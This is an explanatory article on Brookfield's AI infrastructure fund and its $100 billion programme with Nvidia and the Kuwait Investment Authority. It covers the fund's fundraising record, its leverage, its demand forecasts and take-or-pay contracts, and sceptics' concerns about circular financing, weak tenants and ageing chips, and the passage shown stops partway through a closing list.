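# Brookfield's AI infrastructure fund and its $100 billion programme with Nvidia and Kuwait

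## The fund, its partners and the money raised so far

The Brookfield Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Fund (BAIIF) is a private investment fund for the power plants, land, data centres and computers that AI needs. Brookfield Asset Management, an investment manager based in New York, launched it on 19 November 2025 with two founding partners, the chip designer Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA), Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund. Brookfield is seeking $10 billion from investors for the fund. It wants to combine that sum with money from other investors and lenders in a programme to buy or build up to $100 billion of assets.

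At the launch, Brookfield (2025) also announced that investors, including itself and the two partners, had already made capital commitments of $5 billion, half of the fund's target. A capital commitment is a binding promise to pay money into a fund when the manager calls for it. Investors usually pay little at signing, and the manager draws the money later as it finds assets to buy.

### What the fund is for

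Brookfield named four areas of investment:

- **AI factories.** This is Nvidia's name, adopted by Brookfield, for data centres built around large clusters of AI chips. Most of those chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), the type that does most AI computation. The fund's AI factories will mainly follow an Nvidia blueprint designed for its Vera Rubin generation of chips.
- **Behind-the-meter power.** This is electricity generated on or beside the customer's site and used there without passing through the public grid.
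- **Compute.** Here the fund would own the computing equipment as well as the building around it, and supply capacity to governments and large companies. Companies whose main business is buying GPUs and renting out their use are known as neoclouds. Government demand comes largely from interest in sovereign AI, meaning computing capacity kept within a country so that its data and critical systems stay under national jurisdiction.
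- **"Strategic adjacencies".** Brookfield's loosest category takes in related businesses and capital partnerships anywhere in the AI supply chain.

Sikander Rashid, who runs Brookfield's AI infrastructure business, told analysts in August 2026 that more than half of the fund's scope would be outside data centres, according to Brookfield's *Q2 2026 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript* (2026). He said the fund is meant to develop large AI sites and the power to run them, whereas Brookfield's older funds have broader purposes. The main infrastructure fund buys data centres as one sector among many, often when they are already built and earning money, and the energy transition fund develops renewable power for all kinds of customers.

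On the same call, however, Connor Teskey, the chief executive, said that Brookfield's deals in energy, data centres and compute were "not all going in the AI fund", and that its property, credit, infrastructure and energy funds were taking some of them. A large Brookfield AI deal may therefore not involve the fund.

Many of the sums Brookfield announces also come from framework agreements, which set the terms and maximum size of future deals. The parties must still sign each deal separately. Customer contracts are much firmer, especially take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. Brookfield's argument that AI facilities are safe investments depends on such contracts.

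### What each partner brings and gains

Brookfield manages over $1 trillion for pension plans, sovereign wealth funds, insurers and private individuals. It also has experience owning and building infrastructure. Rashid says it runs about $85 billion of digital infrastructure, including six data-centre businesses, and one of the world's largest energy businesses. Brookfield has committed some of its own money to the fund.

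Brookfield's main reward is fees. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Brookfield (2026) expected about $680 million a year in fees from $68 billion of committed money that it had not yet invested, an average rate of 1%. At that rate, a full $10 billion fund would bring in about $100 million a year, though the fund's own terms may differ. Teskey told analysts that very large deals also let Brookfield offer its biggest clients a direct stake, and that clients who want such stakes commit more to its other funds. He also expected extra fees for arranging the transactions and their financing.

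Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, contributes money and the blueprint for the AI factories. The fund also gains a working relationship with Nvidia, which Rashid counted among its advantages, since chips and power are the two main bottlenecks. In return, Nvidia gets a share of any profits and probably orders for its chips. Sceptics of the programme dislike that Nvidia is both an investor and a supplier.

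Brookfield did not disclose the size of Nvidia's stake at the launch. The size became public ten months later, in the week of Brookfield's investor day on 17 September 2026. An investor document put it at $2 billion, according to a report on a Chinese financial news site, 金融界's *英伟达(NVDA.US)再加码AI基建 向Brookfield(BAM.US)全球AI基金投入20亿美元 后者拟募资100亿美元* (2026). That headline describes the money as invested, while 金融界's *AI算力大事追踪* (2026), a market round-up published the same day, describes it as pledged. "Pledged" is the safer reading, because investors in this type of fund pay when called upon.

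The September report treats Nvidia's $2 billion as the investment announced in 2025, so it should be part of the original $5 billion. Nvidia would then account for 40% of the money committed at launch, and 20% of the fund if Brookfield reaches its target. The remaining $3 billion came from Brookfield, KIA and the other early investors, so investors who were neither managing the fund nor selling it equipment had promised less than $3 billion.

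KIA invests Kuwait's state wealth, most of which comes from oil. It provides long-term capital and gains a stake in AI infrastructure without having to build or run it. As a founding investor, it is also an obvious candidate for the direct stakes that Brookfield offers to large clients. The size of its commitment is not public. Brookfield named no sum at the launch, and the report that revealed Nvidia's figure included none for KIA.

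The partnership is not exclusive. Nvidia and KIA also back an AI infrastructure venture of KKR, one of Brookfield's main rivals. *Nvidia lines up Wall Street for a $500bn AI package* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia was in talks with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR about a $500 billion package for AI infrastructure.

### How $10 billion could become $100 billion

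Co-investment and asset-level debt are supposed to multiply the fund's own money. Co-investment is money that investors put directly into one of a fund's deals, alongside the fund. Asset-level debt is borrowing secured on a single project and repaid from that project's income. Brookfield mentioned both at the launch and again in August 2026 but gave no ratio either time, so the numbers that follow are only illustrative.

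If a site costs $10 billion to build and equip, the fund might put in $1 billion of equity, co-investors another $1 billion, and lenders the remaining $8 billion, lent against the site's future income. Ten such projects would use up a $10 billion fund and create $100 billion of assets, funded by $10 billion from the fund, $10 billion from co-investors and $80 billion of debt. Co-investors also keep the fund from betting too much on one site, which is the reason Rashid gave for the structure. Without them, the fund would have to put $2 billion, a fifth of its money, into the first project.

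Total assets equal the fund's money plus co-investment, divided by the share of the cost that debt does not cover. With 80% debt, that share is 0.2, so every dollar of equity supports five dollars of assets.

| Illustrative case ($ billion) | Fund | Co-investment | Asset-level debt | Total assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fund, 80% debt | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Half the fund, same ratios | 5 | 5 | 40 | 50 |
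| Half the fund, more co-investment | 5 | 15 | 80 | 100 |
| Full fund, 60% debt | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |

At the ratios of the first case, the $5 billion committed at launch supports $50 billion of assets. To reach $100 billion with the fund half full, Brookfield would need co-investors to put in three times as much as the fund does. If lenders covered 60% of the cost instead of 80%, even a full fund would need $30 billion from co-investors.

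If lenders supply 80% of the money, the programme depends more on them than on the fund's own investors. In August, TD Cowen analyst Cherilyn Radbourne asked whether credit markets could finance all the AI projects the industry had proposed. Teskey answered "absolutely" and said Brookfield was borrowing record amounts at attractive rates. Heavy borrowing also magnifies losses. With 80% debt, a 10% fall in the value of the assets would erase half of what the fund and its co-investors put in.

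Brookfield described the programme's total as "up to" $100 billion at the launch, "over" $100 billion in its results published in February 2026, and "roughly" $100 billion of opportunities in August. Two other sums of the same size are easy to confuse with this total. Brookfield said at the launch that it had already invested more than $100 billion in digital infrastructure and clean power. In July 2026 it also announced plans for a single AI campus in Kentucky that it expects to attract up to $100 billion of private investment.

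### The fundraising record

A fund of this kind raises money in stages, formally admitting its first group of investors at the "first close" and others later. The manager commonly starts earning fees around the first close. Brookfield's finance chief, Hadley Peer Marshall, told analysts this would be the case for two of its other funds.

The fund's first close came later than Brookfield planned. PE Insights' *Brookfield smashes fundraising record, lifts credit reach with Oaktree acquisition*, an account of the results for the third quarter of 2025, reports that the company expected it before the end of that year. In February 2026 Brookfield moved the date to the first half of 2026. It also counted the full $5 billion for the fund as money raised in the last quarter of 2025, a seventh of the record $35 billion that the whole firm raised that quarter.

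When Radbourne asked in May how fundraising for the AI fund was going, Teskey gave no total. He talked instead about the fund's first deal, a partnership with the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, and plans to enlarge that deal (Brookfield, *Q1 2026 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript*, 2026).

The fund held its first close at the end of June 2026. In August Brookfield reported that the close had brought "total commitments to date to $5 billion", the same figure as at the fund's launch seven months before the close. Brookfield's other figures for the quarter suggest that the fund raised little new money. Its infrastructure arm raised $10 billion between April and June, of which $9.7 billion went to three other products. That leaves about $300 million for everything else, including the AI fund, and some of that may be rounding.

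The first close seems mostly to have formalised commitments that Brookfield had announced in November. Weil, the law firm that advised Brookfield on the fund, had already described those commitments as a "$5B initial closing". Both labels may be correct if the founding partners signed in November and Brookfield reserved "first close" for the date it opened the fund to a wider group. Either way, it would be wrong to add the two together to get $10 billion.

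In August, Rashid said that demand from institutions remained very strong and that Brookfield was in advanced talks with a number of industrial partners. He also acknowledged that several rival AI funds had appeared since the launch, which gives investors more options.

The fund's target was still $10 billion at the September investor day. Brookfield told investors that it aimed to double fee-earning assets across the whole firm to $1.3 trillion by 2031, with infrastructure making up about 16% of them.

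Brookfield's results for the third quarter of 2026 make the fund's total less clear. On 6 November Brookfield (2026) reported raising $25 billion across the firm in the quarter and $123 billion in the year to date. An automated digest of the company's filing, secwatch.observer's *Brookfield Asset Management Q3 FRE $864M (+15%), DE $763M (+15%)* (2026), lists $10 billion for AI infrastructure and infrastructure debt combined, apparently over the previous twelve months. That figure doesn't show that the AI fund is full, because it includes infrastructure debt, a separate Brookfield business that lends to projects and whose investors are not investors in the AI fund.

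Earlier results show that Brookfield raised $1.4 billion for an infrastructure debt fund in the last quarter of 2025 and about $600 million for its infrastructure debt strategy in the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting that $2 billion from the combined total leaves at most $8 billion for AI infrastructure, including the $5 billion announced at launch. The true figure is probably lower, since the debt business was nearing its own final close and likely raised money in the other two quarters as well. This suggests the fund had between $5 billion and $8 billion of commitments by the autumn of 2026. The firmest figure for the fund alone is still the $5 billion that Brookfield reported in August.

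## Brookfield's case: AI facilities as contracted infrastructure

Brookfield argues that investors can profit from AI without guessing which AI companies will succeed. AI needs vast amounts of equipment, but power and suitable land are scarce. A firm that can supply all three together should build faster than its rivals, and customers in a hurry will sign long contracts with it. If those contracts cover the cost of the equipment plus a profit, the owner makes money whichever model or chip succeeds. On Brookfield's August 2026 earnings call, Rashid described the fund's assets as physical infrastructure and "not a technology bet".

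### How much demand Brookfield expects

Brookfield's best-known estimate is that AI will require more than $7 trillion of infrastructure over ten years. The figure comes from *Building the Backbone of AI* (2025), a white paper Brookfield published three months before the fund's launch. RENX reported that Rashid repeated the figure at the launch. Brookfield's infographic *What's behind the AI opportunity when you strip away the hype?* (2026) divides the same total slightly differently.

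| Spending ($ trillion) | White paper, 2025 | Infographic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, mainly GPUs | 4 | 3.5 |
| AI factories, including land | 2 | 2 |
| Power and transmission | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strategic adjacencies | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

The white paper includes some of the forecasts behind the total. Brookfield expects AI data centres to grow from about 7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2024 to 82 gigawatts by 2034. One gigawatt is enough to power a midsize city. Brookfield also expects the number of GPUs in use to rise from 7 million to 45 million, with more than $4 trillion of sales during that growth. It credits these figures to "internal research" and does not explain the method, so outsiders cannot check them.

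It is also unclear what the $7 trillion covers. The white paper's main text spreads it over ten years, but an endnote says fifteen, which would lower average spending from $700 billion a year to about $470 billion. In an interview for Infralogic's *Brookfield’s wide-ranging AI infrastructure strategy*, Rashid described $7 trillion as the opportunity in North America and Europe alone. By August 2026 he had raised the estimate to $10 trillion, without giving a period or explaining the increase. In December, Brookfield's *Building the Backbone of AI*, a web page with the same title as the white paper, still gave $7 trillion.

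An outside estimate from the property firm JLL is of similar size, although it isn't limited to AI. According to Infralogic, JLL expects the world to add nearly 100 gigawatts of data centres between 2026 and 2030, at a cost of up to $3 trillion, or $600 billion a year.

Brookfield's estimate of the benefits is less reliable. Rashid set the $10 trillion cost against potential productivity gains of $10 trillion a year. The white paper gives the same annual figure and cites the research firm IDC. But in another 2025 article, Brookfield says IDC forecast that generative AI would add nearly $10 trillion to world output over a decade, or about $1 trillion a year on average. If the ten-year figure is right, the gains would take about a decade, rather than a year, to match the cost of the infrastructure.

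Brookfield also uses the Jevons paradox to explain why demand for equipment would keep growing as AI becomes more efficient. The paradox is that people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper. In the white paper, Brookfield gives the example of electricity, whose inflation-adjusted price fell by about 65% over 70 years while consumption rose about fifteenfold. Total spending therefore grew about fivefold.

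Demand for AI would need to respond much more strongly to falling prices. Brookfield notes that the price OpenAI charged developers fell by 99% in the 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Usage must grow a hundredfold to keep spending level after such a fall. Brookfield expects much of this growth to come from AI agents, which run models many times to complete one task. It also expects governments to buy more computing capacity. The EU, for example, plans a €20 billion fund to support four sites with roughly 100,000 advanced chips each.

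The fund needs enough reliable customers willing to sign contracts on good terms, but it does not need these forecasts to be exact. Its $100 billion programme would be 1.4% of a $7 trillion market, or 2.9% if Brookfield's estimate were twice the true figure.

### Power, land and coordination

Brookfield considers power the largest bottleneck. Rashid told analysts in August that the United States needs 100 gigawatts for AI over the next ten years but that the grid can supply only 30. According to the white paper, new US projects wait an average of six years for a grid connection, and nearly ten in markets such as California.

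A developer can avoid that wait by using behind-the-meter power or by building on land that already has the right connections. Brookfield's planned campus in Kentucky, for instance, would occupy a former uranium enrichment site with existing transmission lines, water and fibre.

Rashid told Walker (2026), in *Brookfield’s vision for the ‘backbone of AI’*, that the world has enough capital and that the real constraints are power and, potentially, GPUs and memory. He acknowledged that capital could run short over the following 12 to 18 months, but thought a higher cost of capital could resolve the shortage. If money were the main constraint, any large investor could compete on equal terms, but Brookfield bases its claim to an advantage on its power business and its relationships with chip companies.

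Brookfield's last argument concerns coordination. A finished data centre earns nothing until it has power and chips, and a delay to one part can leave the rest idle. Rashid said that large companies and governments are poorly placed to coordinate many suppliers when speed matters, and want one partner to handle the whole project. He also told Walker to expect "casualties" among newcomers, some of whom may agree to unrealistic construction schedules.

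One experienced developer would plausibly avoid some delays, but Rashid gave no construction times on the August call to show that Brookfield builds faster. The single partner is also Brookfield as a whole, rather than the AI fund. Infralogic reports that Radiant, the fund's computing company, has access to more than 45 gigawatts of renewable power, but companies in Brookfield's older funds own that power. Data4, Brookfield's European data-centre business, is also outside the fund. A project that combines these businesses may therefore require funds with different investors to agree on prices.

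### Why AI has its own fund

Rashid told Infralogic that AI projects are large enough that they could leave a traditional infrastructure or energy transition fund with too much money in one area. Brookfield's flagship infrastructure fund invests across five sectors. It had $26 billion of commitments by November 2026, according to secwatch.observer. If that fund supplied the $10 billion Brookfield wants for AI, AI would account for 38% of its commitments.

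A separate fund lets investors choose how much exposure to AI they want, while those in the older funds keep a more varied portfolio. It does not make the AI investments any less concentrated. The separation is only partial, since the older funds still make some AI investments.

Brookfield already had a precedent for a separate AI infrastructure fund. It launched its first energy transition fund in 2021, when renewable energy had become too large and specialised to sit only in the flagship fund. The second energy transition fund closed at $20 billion, $5 billion more than the first, according to Brookfield Asset Management's *Q3 2025 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript* (2025). At the September 2025 investor day, Teskey said the energy transition business was bringing in over $400 million a year and that AI infrastructure also needed its own pool of capital, according to the event transcript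 (Brookfield Asset Management, 2025). Brookfield thus has a commercial reason for a separate fund as well as a concern about risk.

The AI fund also takes a different kind of risk from Brookfield's broader funds, because it develops new sites for a single industry. It will own computing equipment too, which many infrastructure investors have never owned.

More than half of the fund's scope is outside data centres. Rashid said this is because power, computing and related businesses have less competition and more attractive returns. He also expects power and computing to account for 60% of AI infrastructure spending over the next ten years, which falls between Brookfield's published estimates of 64% in the white paper and 57% in the infographic.

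However, power alone is only about 7% of the total in both. Brookfield's strongest advantage is in power, but most of the spending outside data centres will be on chips, which lose value much faster than power plants.

### Contracts that repay the investment

Brookfield's central financial claim is that each contract should repay the investment and earn a return within its term. Teskey told analysts in August that Brookfield does this "without taking any recontracting or terminal value risk". Recontracting risk is the chance that no customer will renew on good terms, and terminal value risk is the chance that the asset will be worth less than expected when the contract ends.

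Take-or-pay contracts make it possible to treat AI facilities as contracted infrastructure. A customer owes the same amount even if its AI model fails or its engineers find a way to use fewer chips.

Suppose an asset costs $1 billion, the owner wants a return of 12% a year, and the asset will be worth nothing when the contract ends. If the customer pays the same amount at the end of each year, the required payment after running costs is:

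annual payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the annual return, or 0.12, and n is the length of the contract in years.

| Contract length | Annual payment after running costs | Total over the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $277 million | $1.39 billion |
| 15 years | $147 million | $2.20 billion |
| 20 years | $134 million | $2.68 billion |

In the first year, $120 million of the payment under each contract is the owner's 12% return, and the rest repays the original investment. That repayment is $157 million under the five-year contract but only $27 million under the fifteen-year contract. The 12% is illustrative. Marshall told analysts that the flagship infrastructure funds have consistently earned returns in the mid-teens. At 15%, the five-year payment would be $298 million.

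Contract length matters more for chips because they become outdated so quickly. According to the white paper, a new generation of AI chips arrives every 12 to 18 months, so a five-year contract would span three to five generations. At $147 million a year, the owner would earn a 12% return over a fifteen-year contract. If a customer paid the same annual price but signed for only five years, the owner would still need to recover $830 million to earn that return, by selling the five-year-old chips or renting them out again.

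Newer chips also do more work with the same power. According to Nvidia figures in the white paper, its Hopper chips use about 10 joules to produce a token, the small unit of text that AI models process, while the next generation, Blackwell, uses 0.4. Where power is scarce, a site's owner has a strong reason to replace old chips, although a shortage of new chips could keep old ones in use longer.

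A power plant keeps its value better because electricity from an old plant is as useful as electricity from a new one. If a customer leaves after five years, the owner can look for another. This is harder for a behind-the-meter plant with no grid connection, which needs a new customer at the same site unless the owner can move the equipment. Power plants can also get much longer contracts. Teskey mentioned terms of 20 or 25 years, which spread the cost and keep annual payments low.

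Brookfield says in the white paper that it seeks four- or five-year take-or-pay contracts for GPUs with creditworthy customers, to cover the period when the chips are most useful. Radiant's contracts run for more than five years, according to Infralogic. If such a contract covers the full cost of the chips, any later rental income is a bonus. Brookfield expects customers to be more likely to renew if they also have a long lease on the data centre.

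It is unclear whether customers will pay enough. Brookfield estimates that Amazon's cloud business earns returns of 25–30% on AI computing before any borrowing, which suggests high prices are possible. But Amazon also sells software and other services with its chips, so an owner that rents out only the chips may earn less.

Buildings can become outdated as well. The white paper shows the power needed by each rack of Nvidia chips rising from 50 kilowatts in 2022 to an expected 600 in 2026. Brookfield's solution is to design sites with power and cooling systems it can upgrade without replacing the whole building.

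These contracts all depend on the customer being able to pay. Rashid told Infralogic that customers with weak credit ratings often have full or partial support from a stronger company. That helps if the stronger company has guaranteed the payments, but a company that only owns shares in the customer is not obliged to pay. Some lenders remain wary of these customers.

### Brookfield's answer to fears of overbuilding

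Brookfield has changed its answer to the claim that the industry is building too much. In the August 2025 white paper, it saw "little risk of overbuilding". A year later, Rashid told analysts that questions about excess capacity were reasonable and that some investors would inevitably waste money, as they did in the railway boom of the 1800s and the fibre-optic boom of the early 2000s. He said Brookfield does not need to forecast the AI market perfectly because it does not invest speculatively. Teskey also said "We don't build on spec", and Brookfield says it builds only after securing long-term revenue.

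This is a better argument than the one in the white paper, because it could hold even if Brookfield's demand forecasts are wrong. Suppose a glut of data centres halves the price of computing in 2029. An owner that built without a customer would get the lower price, while one with a take-or-pay contract would keep receiving the agreed payments. The customer would bear the loss, provided it could still pay.

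Brookfield can ask for such terms because chips and power are currently scarce. When Morgan Stanley analyst Michael Cyprys asked whether computing capacity would eventually become a commodity, Rashid said the shortages would help Brookfield win attractive long-term contracts. He did not say what would happen when the shortages eased.

Signed contracts would still protect Brookfield at that point, but new customers could demand lower prices or shorter terms. If Brookfield kept its rule against speculative building, it might find too few suitable projects. Its investors would avoid losses on empty data centres, but the programme could end up well short of $100 billion.

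## The sceptics' case: Nvidia's double role, weak tenants and ageing chips

Most of the doubts that apply to the fund are about AI financing in general. Critics say that suppliers are helping to pay for their own sales, that many customers are too weak to honour long contracts, and that chips may lose their value before they earn back their cost. Only Nvidia's double role came up in coverage of the fund itself. Reporting on the launch for the property news site The Real Deal, Walter-Warner (2025) described Nvidia as "both a beneficiary of the boom and an investor in its infrastructure", and linked several days of falling share prices to worries about an AI bubble.

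### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in its customers or lends to them, and they use the money to buy its products. Fortune (2025) applied the term that September to a series of Nvidia deals, the largest of which was a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to help fund its data centres. Suppliers in many industries finance their customers to some degree, but sceptics worry that investors can no longer tell how many chips Nvidia's customers would buy without its help.

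The fund fits this pattern on a small scale. If $40 billion of the $100 billion programme went to Nvidia systems, a 5% profit margin on those sales would cover the loss of Nvidia's entire $2 billion stake. Nvidia's decision to invest is therefore weak evidence that the other investors will do well.

One reply to this objection is that Nvidia's $2 billion would cover only 5% of the $40 billion, so other investors and lenders would have to provide nearly all the money. Most of them earn nothing from chip sales, so they have good reason to reject a project that benefits only Nvidia.

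In a comment on StorageNewsletter's *Nvidia Partners With Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR* (2026), the site's editors pointed out that Brookfield and three of its rivals already own shares in, or lend to, companies that buy Nvidia's chips. A firm in that position may want the spending to continue to protect its earlier investments.

### The $500 billion financing platforms

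The dispute grew in August 2026, when Nvidia announced a much larger plan with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The seven companies want to set up "compute financing platforms" that would raise more than $500 billion over time for Nvidia's customers. According to the joint announcement, published by Apollo (2026), they had signed memorandums of understanding but not final agreements.

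Third parties are to supply the money. Roytburg (2026), in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*, expected most of it to come from insurers and retirement funds, because they want long-lasting investments to match obligations that are decades away.

The companies gave few details of how the platforms would work. Brush, King and Gillespie (2026), in *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment*, relied on an unnamed person familiar with the plan for the following outline:

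1. A company created for the purpose borrows money, possibly tens of billions of dollars at a time.
2. It offers computing equipment as collateral and leases that equipment to Nvidia's customers.
3. If a customer drops out, the equipment can go to another one, which reduces the risk to lenders.

Executives also indicated that many deals already under way would count towards the total, so the $500 billion is not all new money.

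This plan is separate from the Brookfield fund. The platforms would mainly lend to Nvidia's customers, while the fund buys and builds its own assets. The partners' announcement did not mention the fund, although Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, called compute "a core pillar of the Brookfield AI infrastructure strategy". A platform might later lend to one of the fund's projects, but until then none of the $500 billion counts towards the $100 billion programme.

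Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management told Brush and colleagues that the plan effectively made Nvidia's products cheaper without cutting their prices. He thought it would make future demand more sensitive to credit conditions, and make it harder to tell whether that demand was real. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, was more concerned about whose money was at stake. Roytburg quotes him as calling it "nerve-racking" to draw on savings whose owners want safety. In Fierce Network's *Nvidia’s $500B private equity AI funding deal isn’t a good sign*, the analyst Scott Raynovich compared Nvidia with Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker that lent heavily to its customers before the crash of the early 2000s.

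Nvidia replied the next day in a blog post, *NVIDIA AI Factory Compute Is Becoming an Investable Asset Class*. The company argued that the plan addresses the accusation of circular financing because each financial firm will judge the customer, the demand, the cash flow and the equipment's future value for itself. Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore agreed that the plan eased the concern because outsiders would provide most of the capital.

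In the same post, however, Nvidia offered to support the residual value of the equipment, or what the chips are still worth later in their lives, in some deals, up to 25% of an "opportunity". If the limit applies to the whole cost of a deal, Nvidia could be liable for up to $2.5 billion on a $10 billion project. That protection gives lenders less reason to worry about how quickly the chips age, one of the main risks they are supposed to judge. They would still carry most of the risk, so the reply still holds, but less strongly. Nvidia made this offer for the new platforms, not for Brookfield's fund.

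### Tenants with little credit history

Brookfield's case rests on take-or-pay contracts, which work only if the customer can pay. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, have strong credit and commonly sign for 10 to 15 years. Neoclouds and AI labs are much younger, and many have junk credit ratings or none. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Data centre financing* says that customers of AI data centres tend to sign shorter contracts, even though the equipment inside can cost roughly four times as much as the building.

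The Dutch bank NIBC, a major lender to digital infrastructure, said in *What will it take for Europe to deploy and finance AI gigafactory* (2026) that it would not currently finance a large AI facility that relies on a neocloud as its only anchor tenant. It said this was because neoclouds have very little credit history, depend on volatile cycles of GPU upgrades, and face uncertain long-term survival. NIBC would still accept them as part of a broader mix of tenants. The bank was discussing AI facilities in general and did not single out Brookfield.

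Other lenders are willing to take the risk on stricter terms. According to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*, funds managed by Pimco, Blue Owl and LuminArx led a $1.4 billion loan to the neocloud Nscale. The loan pays for GPUs tied to customer contracts that Nscale has already signed, and Nscale can draw the money only as it installs the hardware. The lenders are ultimately relying on Nscale's customers to pay, so the loan is safest if those customers have better credit than Nscale.

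Brookfield's reply, made by Rashid, is that stronger companies often support weak customers. Infralogic's examples were Nvidia's backing of the neoclouds CoreWeave and Lambda, Microsoft's backing of OpenAI, and the stakes that Nvidia, Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic.

Those examples are shareholdings rather than guarantees. A shareholder may choose to rescue the company to protect its investment or its sales, but the data centre's owner cannot force the shareholder to do so.

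CoreWeave's bonds show how little lenders value having Nvidia as a shareholder. In October 2026 the yield on one of them rose above 16%, past the level that usually signals distress, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). The company had about $50 billion of debt. Insuring $10 million of it against default cost around $1 million a year, which implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. Insurance prices tend to overstate the odds of default because sellers also charge for taking the risk. Still, bond investors would probably not have demanded such high yields if they had expected Nvidia to cover all of CoreWeave's debts.

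Brush and colleagues report that Nvidia had been in talks to guarantee as much as $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease computing power at a site in Ohio. Such a guarantee would answer the objection about weak tenants but revive the one about circular financing, because Nvidia would be covering its own customer's bills.

The fund cannot avoid the problem by refusing to rent to neoclouds, because it will do a neocloud's job itself through Radiant. Infralogic expects it to serve AI labs without investment-grade ratings as well as large technology companies. How safe its income is will depend on the mix of these customers and the wording of any guarantees.

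### Ageing chips and overbuilding

Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, is the best-known critic of how companies account for chips. In November 2025 he accused the big technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, which makes current profits look higher. Buying $1 billion of chips reduces reported profit by $167 million a year if the cost is spread over six years, and by $333 million a year if it is spread over three. That December, Fortune (2025) reported Burry's estimate that these companies would understate the cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

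Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* explains that Burry expected chips to become obsolete in two or three years, while hyperscalers generally assume five or six. Among neoclouds, CoreWeave uses six years and its competitor Nebius uses four, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*. Burry was criticising technology companies' accounts, but the useful life of chips also matters to the fund whenever it owns them. If he is right, its contracts of about five years would outlast the chips.

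Evidence from 2026 mostly favours the longer estimates. Nvidia says customers still use its A100 chip commercially, six years after its introduction, and are reserving capacity for several more years. It also reports rising rents for the H100, a newer chip from 2022:

| H100 rental price per hour | October 2025 | Later price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year rental | $1.70 | $2.35 (March 2026) | 38% |
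| On-demand, median | $2.00 | $2.70 (June 2026) | 35% |

If chips became worthless after three years, these rents should have been collapsing. But Nvidia chose the figures, which cover at most eight months of a severe shortage and end before the October sell-off. They show that old chips can keep their value while computing power is scarce, but they give investors little evidence of what would happen in a glut.

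Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* describes how a chip could lose its value. More efficient new chips push down the price of AI output. Once an old chip's output sells for less than the cost of its power and cooling, the chip is worth almost nothing, whatever its book value. The H100 was far from that point in mid-2026. Including its share of the server and cooling, it uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, which would cost about 15 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with rent of $2.70 an hour. Where power is scarce, though, an owner might replace it much sooner.

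Overbuilding would make the glut come sooner. In *Boom, Bubble or Benign*, a report for the credit research firm CreditSights, Cisar (2026) compared the surge in high-yield data-centre debt with earlier credit-fuelled booms that ended in stress. She also listed asset-secured loans and backing from hyperscalers among the sector's strengths. Brookfield addresses the risk of overbuilding with a rule against speculative building, but a glut caused by others could still bankrupt its customers.

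### What a default would cost

In the earlier example of $1 billion of chips on a five-year contract, the customer owes $277 million a year, enough to repay the investment and earn the owner 12%. If the customer stops paying after year three, the owner will have received $832 million, of which $301 million was its return and $531 million repaid the investment. The owner would still need to recover about $469 million from chips that are three years old.

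Suppose also that debt covered 80% of the cost and that the owner has repaid lenders and equity investors at the same pace. Lenders are then still owed $375 million, and the equity investors' remaining stake is $94 million. The table shows what each group would recover if a new customer immediately rented the chips for the remaining two years. For simplicity, it discounts all future rent at the same 12% rate and treats the chips as worthless after year five.

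| New rent, as a share of the old | Value of the rent ($ million) | Lenders recover | Equity recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 469 | 375 | 94 |
| 90% | 422 | 375 | 47 |
| 80% | 375 | 375 | 0 |
| 50% | 234 | 234 | 0 |

A 10% fall in rent costs the equity investors half of what they have left, and a 20% fall costs them all of it. Without debt, the owner would lose 10% and 20% from the same falls. If rent halves, the lenders also lose $141 million.

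The outcome depends heavily on how long the chips last. At half the old rent, the owner would need about four and a half more years to recover the full $469 million, by which time the chips would be more than seven years old. Earning rent for that long is plausible if the A100's record is a good guide, but impossible if Burry is right. If rents had risen since the contract began, as H100 rents did in early 2026, the owner could gain from a default.

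The value of the chips after a default also depends on why the tenant failed. An AI lab might fail because a competitor has a better model, while other companies still want its chips. A neocloud is more likely to fail when rents fall, since rent is its main income, so the owner would get the chips back just when they were worth least. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) warns of this problem on a larger scale, with weak AI revenue hurting chip suppliers, cloud companies, AI labs and lenders at once.

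Finding a new customer also takes skill. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) discusses a $5 billion debt facility for Elon Musk's company xAI. If xAI defaults, the lenders can take over its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it out. McNulty doubts they would want to, because about 9% of such chips fail each year and a cluster's value depends on the staff who know how to run it. Brookfield may be better placed than an ordinary lender because Radiant runs GPUs as its business.

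### Where the two sides disagree

Brookfield and the sceptics agree that AI needs a lot of equipment and that some investors will lose money, but they disagree on four questions that evidence could settle.

- Will the equity arrive, and the debt with it? Teskey had no doubts about credit markets in August 2026. By November, according to Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, banks were selling loans tied to data centres and chips to reduce their exposure. A rise in US interest rates had also drawn attention to the cost of such borrowing, as The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* noted. Other lenders may buy what the banks sell, but they could charge more or lend a smaller share of each project, leaving the fund and its co-investors to find more equity.
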